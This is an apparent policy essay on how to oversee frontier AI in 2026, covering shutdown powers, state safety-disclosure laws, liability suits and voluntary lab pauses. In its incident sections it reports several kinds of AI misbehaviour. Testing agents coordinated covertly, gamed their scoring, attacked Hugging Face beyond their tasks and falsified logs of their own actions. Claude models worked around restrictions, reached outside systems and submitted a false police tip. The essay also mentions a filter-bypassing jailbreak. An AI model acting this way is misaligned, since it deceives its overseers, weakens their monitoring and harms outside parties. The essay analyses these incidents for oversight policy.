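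The June order gave developers some reason to worry. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) relays an Axios report that Anthropic had notified the government several times before releasing one of the two models, and that the government had not objected. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) says the government acted after Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and also its competitor, raised concerns about a vulnerability. Unlike the developer, a rival has an incentive to report problems, and may report too many or exaggerate them. Outside researchers might also hesitate to share a discovery if they thought officials would overreact. But this is only one case, and it does not show that developers have begun to hide problems.

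Any serious penalty for a dangerous model, not just a shutdown, gives companies some incentive to stay silent about problems. Lyons prefers lawsuits, but a company that expects to be sued also has reason not to write down what is wrong with its model.

A law can reduce the incentive to hide faults by giving developers time to fix those they report and by punishing concealment more severely than the fault itself. Outside testing also helps because the regulator then relies less on what developers volunteer. The concern about concealment is strongest when officials can stop a model immediately over any reported flaw. If they could order a shutdown only when a danger was severe and the developer could not fix it in time, developers would risk much less by reporting faults.

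### The government could gain power over its citizens

People use AI models to find information, write and argue. A government that controls which models they may use therefore gains some control over what they can learn and say, even if it treats every company fairly.

Loesel's main example is China. In 2022, the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. The next year, it required public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before release. Loesel says officials intended registration to be a light requirement, but began to withhold it until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values". This turned registration into a licence and let the government decide what AI products could output.

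American law gives citizens more protection. EFF challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. Under the amendment, courts also generally disfavor "prior restraint", a requirement to get the government's permission before expressing something. But courts have not settled how far these principles protect AI models, and EFF acknowledges that the models raise new questions.

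Holding models back from the public can also widen the gap between people who have powerful AI and people who do not. In remarks quoted by Encode, an AI policy group, Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned that barriers to release would lengthen the time that companies have advanced models that the public and independent experts cannot examine. Government agencies might have these models too. Loesel describes a White House proposal that would have given the National Security Agency early access to new models. A government could then use a model against journalists or defendants who were not allowed to use it themselves.

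Supporters of a blocking power can reply that companies already decide who gets the most capable models. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it gave access to a small group of companies that included Amazon and Google. Without a government power, developers still make that decision, and voters cannot remove their executives.

Legislators can also limit what officials may consider. A Cato Institute analysis of one AI bill suggests requiring the bill's standards to be neutral about content and to suppress nothing beyond a short list of catastrophic harms. An official applying such a rule could stop a model because it helps people make nerve gas, but not because it criticises the president. A law could also bar government agencies from using a model they had withdrawn from the public, except for testing or defence. This would remove most of the advantage officials might gain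 from keeping the model to themselves.

This objection comes closest of those here to opposing any power to stop models. Even a carefully limited law creates an agency and a procedure that a later Congress could expand. Loesel writes that a well-intentioned chokepoint will "inevitably" become a political tool for a later administration. The Chinese example is too weak to support "inevitably", because Beijing faced neither independent courts nor competitive elections, but it is a good reason for Congress to make the power expire unless renewed.

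### What the kill-switch proposals leave open

Many of these objections depend on details that legislators have yet to settle. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, that the proposals for AI kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who may use the switch, what it turns off, and when its use is justified.

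The AI Kill Switch Act and the early version of the FRONTIER Act would both leave the decision to a cabinet secretary. The president can dismiss any cabinet secretary, so this does little to prevent political retaliation. A court would be harder to pressure, but it might act too slowly to stop an attack already under way.

"Switching off an AI" can also mean several things. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a CSET guide for policymakers, describes possible switches at each layer of the technology, from computer chips and data centres to the models and the products built on them. Cutting the power to a data centre would stop a dangerous model, but could also stop unrelated services there. Suspending one customer's account would do much less damage, but would not help if the model itself were out of control. An attacker might also try to take control of a switch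 built into the system.

Klaassen and Frazier's question about justification is probably the hardest. As Feldgoise and colleagues explain, refineries and chemical plants already have emergency systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. A model's danger can't be measured as easily as the pressure in a tank, so someone has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary who issues the order would also make that judgment.

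## The case for oversight without a power to stop models

Some proposals would let a developer decide whether to release its model, but make a careless decision harder to hide and more expensive. The developer would have to publish its safety plans, report serious incidents, let outsiders audit it and pay for the harm its models cause. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law takes this approach.

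Officials who cannot block a model cannot use a block to punish a critic or reward a friend. Their honest mistakes would also do less damage, because a wrong judgement would lead to a bad report rather than a shutdown. This approach avoids many of the objections to a blocking power, but whether it would protect the public depends on how much the remaining tools change what developers do.

### Making safety plans binding

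Under California's SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk and must then follow it. If a company commits in its framework to test models for bioweapons knowledge, then skips the tests to meet a launch date, it has broken the law, even if the model is harmless. The statute, which AGORA reproduces, also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may change its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which makes it harder to drop a precaution quietly.

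A model can be dangerous even while only a company's own staff are using it. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot check them, but employees can expose a false one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their whistleblower rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously.

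New York took longer to settle its rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed a final version closer to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026), and will require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write further rules, so the requirements could become stricter without a new statute.

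Illinois's SB 315 resembles both laws but also requires an independent third-party audit. When the Future of Privacy Forum compared the three in mid-2026, the legislature had passed the bill but the governor had not signed it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
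| **Outside audit** | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used evaluators | Optional, with a similar duty to disclose | Required |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |

CSIS reports that New York's first version of RAISE required outside evaluation but met fierce opposition, and that California's legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it.

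Without an outside standard, a developer can write a vague framework and easily comply with it. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of similar rules in OpenAI's blueprint. Under those rules, a developer would write the framework, report on its own work and decide what to redact, and the yearly audit would mainly check whether it had followed the framework. She suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator in confidence. SB 53 requires developers only to describe and justify their redactions and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

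California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Most of it requires actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if its agents had deceived the company in this way. Regulators can learn a great deal from near misses, but a broader definition that included them could be hard to agree on. Khan points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting serious cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of what companies must report.

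SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. A company might well pay that to release a model a week before its rival. But fines can add up over several violations, and a public finding that a company lied about safety could drive customers away.

Supporters can fairly reply that disclosure is the easiest part of AI oversight to put into practice. Khan agrees, because the leading developers already publish such documents and legislators can copy the format. A disclosure law also doesn't require the government to know how to measure a model's danger, but for the same reason it does little about a company that honestly reports a weak plan.

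### Private evaluators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way to set stronger standards without relying on officials to write technical rules. They call it a regulatory market, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of crashes for self-driving cars.
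2. It licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Each developer has to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules.
4. The government monitors the results and can take away the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Elected officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable. The private regulators would compete for developers' business, which would give them a reason to find cheaper and more accurate tests. They could also change their methods as soon as models changed, without waiting for a legislature to act.

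Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, wants a similar system. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that any attempt to write perfect, fixed rules will fail because AI changes too fast. In *What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, he calls instead for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likewise says that independent verifiers can adapt, unlike static rules. Both men were praising the FRONTIER Act, which also contained an emergency power to restrict models, so supporting private verification does not imply opposing a government power to intervene.

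A licensed verifier could judge whether a company's precautions were adequate to deal with catastrophic risks, which goes well beyond checking whether the company had followed its own plan. Under the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would make that judgment with access to the developer's unredacted records, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Illinois's bill requires audits but doesn't set up a comparable system for licensing the auditors. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study the idea.

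Evaluators may be lenient towards the companies that pay them. If one evaluator becomes known for failing models, developers can hire a more lenient one. In a regulatory market, the threat that a private regulator will lose its licence is supposed to prevent this. That could work for self-driving cars, because crashes are common enough that the government would quickly notice if one regulator's clients had too many.

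If AI catastrophes are as rare as people hope, the government can't reliably judge evaluators by whether their clients cause one. Suppose that a strict evaluator's clients together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient evaluator's clients have a 1 in 100 chance. After ten years, there is still about a 90% chance that the lenient evaluator's clients have caused none. The government would probably renew both licences, even though the lenient evaluator's clients were ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

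The government could instead judge evaluators on things that happen more often. It might retest a sample of the models they passed and count the dangerous abilities they missed. This is reasonable, but officials would then need much of the expertise the market was meant to supply.

Khan suggests making developers rotate their auditors, or having someone else choose them. She also questions whether a private market is necessary. The federal government uses private assessors to check cloud computing services because there are too many for its own staff to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might be quicker to organise and more independent. However, the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Khan accepts that a mix of public and private testing could make sense if the number of models grows.

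### Making developers pay

Liability law makes a developer pay if its carelessness hurts someone, but lets the developer decide which tests to run. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for the cheapest ways to prevent them, and it usually knows more about those than any official.

California's suit against OpenAI is an important test of how far existing law can go. On November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that:

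- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight
- it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later
- it misled customers and the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies
- it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing
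- it obstructed the state's investigation by refusing to provide detailed information

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

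The state is relying on two broad laws that long predate modern AI. One bans unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that endangers or seriously interferes with a whole community, such as polluting its air. The state mainly wants to change how OpenAI tests its models. It wants the company to remove the alleged nuisance, change its practices and pay civil penalties, and Boone says Bonta also wants it to give up any profits from those practices. The complaint's title does not list damages, the money a court awards to compensate victims.

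Bonta wants an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A regulator with a blocking power could typically investigate a company, decide its model was dangerous and issue an order itself, leaving the company to appeal. Bonta has to convince an independent judge, and OpenAI can challenge his evidence before the judge rules. An injunction would bind OpenAI but not its competitors, and it would have to address the violations the state had proved. If OpenAI disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt.

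These protections take time. Bonta sued about four months after the attack, and a complex case can take years to reach trial. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction much sooner, but the state would first have to show that it is likely to win.

An injunction can also be as drastic as a regulator's shutdown order. Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits filed its own *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The group wants a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Anyone who rejects a blocking power but relies on lawsuits should therefore expect plaintiffs to ask judges for very similar orders.

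Judges are harder for a president to pressure than a cabinet secretary is, so this is a safeguard against abuse. But judges don't choose which companies the state sues. California's attorney general, an elected politician, can investigate one developer while leaving its rivals alone. Pusateri complained that the state singled out OpenAI, and a company might make the same kind of complaint about a regulator.

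Damages cannot undo a catastrophe, and a company that could never pay for one has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its models will cause $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. If removing the danger cost $300 million a year, the public would gain far more than that, but the company would save money by doing nothing.

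Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large accidents, because an insurer would want to inspect the company before covering it. But few insurers, if any, could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe either. A better reply is that courts can act on near misses. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, yet California is seeking penalties and an injunction. If near misses were 50 times as common as catastrophes, a penalty of $18 billion for each would add $900 million a year to the developer's expected loss, bringing it to $1 billion a year, which equals the expected harm. It's hard to imagine a court ordering such a penalty for an accident that hurt nobody. An injunction requiring better containment would be more realistic, and would make a similar accident less likely.

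The rules on liability are also unfinished. In its blueprint, OpenAI says the law should preserve accountability for severe harms and should not offer "blanket safe harbors". Khan calls this a stance and not a standard, because the blueprint does not say how careful a developer must be, who may sue, or whether following the framework would count as a defence. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the act, as signed in December 2025, did not let private parties sue under it, so someone harmed by a model would have to sue under another law.

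### An evaluator that can only warn

OpenAI's blueprint is the clearest example of compulsory testing without a power to block. CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release and recommend ways to make them safer. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded, but could still release the model. The law would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, for instance because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

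Khan writes that this would make CAISI, in practice, a team of government testers attached to a disclosure rule. She thinks this would be enough for most purposes but not for catastrophes. If CAISI found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it could publish a warning, and a court could make the company pay damages after an attack, but neither would stop the release.

The deadline would make the protection weakest when CAISI was busiest. If five companies finished new models in the same month, some might reach the public without a completed evaluation. Khan notes that a House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects the cost of scarce experts to be a tighter constraint than computing power. Deadlines are useful because they keep officials from delaying a model indefinitely. She suggests that a missed deadline could instead give CAISI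 a limited extension, which would keep some pressure on officials without automatically releasing an untested model.

Supporters make a good case that a warning can have an effect even if the government can't stop a model. A developer that ignored CAISI's published findings could hardly claim in court later that the harm was unforeseeable. Its customers, investors and insurers would have read the findings too. OpenAI also argues that several sources of expertise are better than "a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan accepts that keeping a government censor out of the release decision is a legitimate aim.

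The effect of a warning would depend on its content. Few executives would release a model after government scientists had publicly concluded that it would probably cause mass deaths. A more likely finding is that the model might give a skilled attacker some extra help, and that its safeguards worked in most tests. A company with a rival close behind has a strong incentive to interpret that finding generously. Even if the company did delay its release, the warning would not oblige its rival to do the same.

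A legislature could deal with such cases by letting the government take CAISI's findings to a judge and ask for a temporary injunction. The judge would decide whether the findings justified a delay. Developers would usually keep control of their releases, but the government would have a limited power to stop one.

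## Do developers restrain themselves without a legal duty?

Opponents of a blocking power often count on developers to hold back dangerous models themselves, while supporters expect competition to keep developers from doing so. Both sides can cite evidence from 2026. The leading developers several times delayed a release or paused training when no law required it. But Anthropic also dropped an important promise, and both Anthropic and OpenAI lost control of models during tests.

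### Releases and training runs that developers held back

The clearest case of restraint is probably Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a public reply in which Amodei lists the delay, along with strict filters against help with biological weapons, among the choices that cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Outsiders can rarely tell how much caution contributed to such a decision.

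OpenAI's pauses mostly followed accidents. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

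OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before staff may use it and another before its release. These changes may do more for safety than the eleven days of lost training, because they have outlasted the pause.

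Anthropic's latest delay was more deliberate. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

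Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run gives rivals a lot of time, but it may do very little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic did not stop its research, so if its researchers find better methods during the delay, the postponed run can use them and make up much of the lost time.

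### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary document that sets out the precautions its models need. The policy used to commit Anthropic to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. In February 2026, two months before it held back Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a third version without those unilateral commitments. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included this change in a list of complaints about the company, and Amodei was replying to that list when he described Anthropic's costly choices.

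According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends the new version by arguing that Anthropic needs flexibility. This is reasonable, given Anthropic's earlier trouble with fixed requirements. But a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping is expensive, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to rewrite the promise.

Calvin also complains that Anthropic was the first company to add a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its existing policy, with no binding rules for models that only Anthropic's staff use. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law, but a company can still easily drop ambitious promises that it keeps in a separate voluntary policy.

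Anthropic held back Mythos Preview even after withdrawing its promise, so it had not given up on caution. But critics no longer had a public commitment to hold it to, and its customers and rivals had less basis for predicting what it would do next time.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A company can pause only for a danger it notices. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the July break-in on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

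On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and set up a shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began working together to trick the automated scoring system into giving them passing scores.

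About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have done so more to learn how the scoring worked than to steal the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. This is worrying because a developer relies on such records to decide whether it needs to stop.

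Many of the agents stopped early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, or a second incident soon afterwards. On July 19, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers and change the settings of an evaluation. By the end of the year the break-in had led to a bill in Congress and a lawsuit by California, but at the time OpenAI alone decided how to respond.

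OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting outside researchers in during its own investigation. It planned to give them two days at its offices but gave them six, along with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The researchers took no payment, though they used free computing credits worth about $400,000.

But OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They write that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this because they would not need an invitation.

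### Incidents that Anthropic found late

Anthropic's known incidents in 2026 were less severe, but it took longer to find some of them. On July 30, it disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet.

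Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a fourth case, from January. Staff discovered it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR for outside scrutiny. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

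Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety.

On October 9, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*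 (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was sensible, but it came two months too late to help the police. The false tip injured nobody, so California's disclosure law probably would not have required Anthropic to report it sooner.

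Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 that a filter against help with known chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months. A developer that sincerely intended to stop if its safeguards failed would have carried on throughout those months, because it would not have known about the gap.

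### What METR could and could not confirm

Anthropic publishes long reports on the dangers of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses among other things the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The company had previously rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low", and now raised it to "low". Its argument has several parts, including these claims:

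- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has failed to discover, is very unlikely.
- If a misaligned model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's monitoring and other precautions would probably prevent it.

METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

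Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. If the July models were safe mostly because they could not do much harm, there will be less reason to think each new generation is safe, unless the safeguards and alignment training improve too.

The reviewers could not confirm that the models were free of hidden misalignment. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

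Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their review, which they describe as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments.

METR has since gained much better access. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team roughly the access an employee has. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators or auditors. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the secret material and publish their conclusions.

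Two METR publications of November 5 show the value and limits of this arrangement. They concern the danger that AI could speed up AI research until humans lose control of the process. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR was able to publish this conclusion even though the company might have found it inconvenient.

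But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. This is a fair reason for secrecy, since publishing the evidence might have intensified the race, but it leaves legislators and the public to take METR's word. METR's disagreement about the threshold also had no automatic consequence, because Anthropic writes the threshold, had updated it since its previous report, and decides what to do when a model crosses it.

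### Would OpenAI's proposed limits work without a law?

OpenAI joined the calls for guardrails on November 30, the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). OpenAI co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

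Any such agreement needs a way to measure ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. A model that gave each correct word a 10% chance would have a perplexity of 10. Better predictions give lower scores, so a limit would presumably set a score that labs could not go below without showing that they had adequate safeguards.

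Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for successful hacks, for instance, can make it better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could obey the limit while its model became more dangerous.

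Even with a perfect measure, a lab could gain by breaking the agreement. In the earlier example of two competing companies, a company that cheats gains 14 instead of 10 on each release for as long as its cheating stays secret. Once its rival finds out and cheats too, both gain only 6 per release, 4 less than if they had kept to the agreement. If the labs caught cheating quickly and expected to compete for many more years, an agreement could hold without a court to enforce it. It would probably fail if cheating could stay hidden for long, or if one lab thought that a single breakthrough would put it permanently ahead. Many people in the industry expect AI that improves itself to provide such a breakthrough.

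Anthropic has acknowledged part of this difficulty. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports its view that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. Embedded evaluators could check this at companies that let them in, but not at a lab that refused to join or a Chinese developer that nobody had persuaded to join. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

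Employees of the leading labs have also asked for government help. In a July letter, they said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of frontier AI, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's proposal could therefore work without a law for a while, among a few companies that watch each other closely. It would be much less reliable once following it became expensive. A law could require every American developer to admit evaluators and could fine those that exceeded the limits, but only an international agreement would bind developers in other countries.

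### How much a company will do alone

Waiting periods roughly show how far a cautious developer will go by itself. Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits, if kept up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, compared with about two months for the longer wait. Anthropic may have good reason to stop at 14 days when its competitors don't wait at all, but this competitive pressure tends to make voluntary rules weaker than their supporters think necessary.

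The overall pace of development is less encouraging. ABC News reported on November 5, 2026 that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*). A company can really pause one project while its overall research speeds up.

Voluntary pauses have worked best when a company was fixing a fault it already knew about. OpenAI disconnected its frontier training from the internet, and Anthropic disconnected its evaluations. Such a pause can end when engineers have fixed the fault, but a pause to wait for better alignment has no clear end point. Anthropic has said it will not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improve, and it will decide for itself when they have improved enough. If a rival releases a strong model in the meantime, Anthropic will have a good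 commercial reason to decide that the filters are ready.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions. A law could provide some of this without letting officials start a pause. For example, it could require a company that had stopped training over a safety problem to state in advance what would have to change, and to have an outside evaluator confirm the change before training resumed.

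Such a law would not affect a developer that never paused. For that case, Lifland supports letting the government block releases and internal training. He sees "many huge problems" with the idea and expects disputed judgements, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. Developers' conduct in 2026 supports his distrust of companies, but it is not evidence that officials would judge the risks better.

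## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to keep two new AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every foreign national. Anthropic had released them three days earlier and could comply only by switching them off for everyone. The US government had never done this to a frontier model. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, so Lutnick used export controls. His order is the main evidence of how a shutdown power works in practice.

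### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, who used it to find and repair flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters blocked dangerous hacking requests along with many harmless ones that looked similar. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before launch, and none found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

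Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the filters, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

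The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction would last "until further notice". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

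Americans could legally keep using both models, but the order covered foreigners even inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

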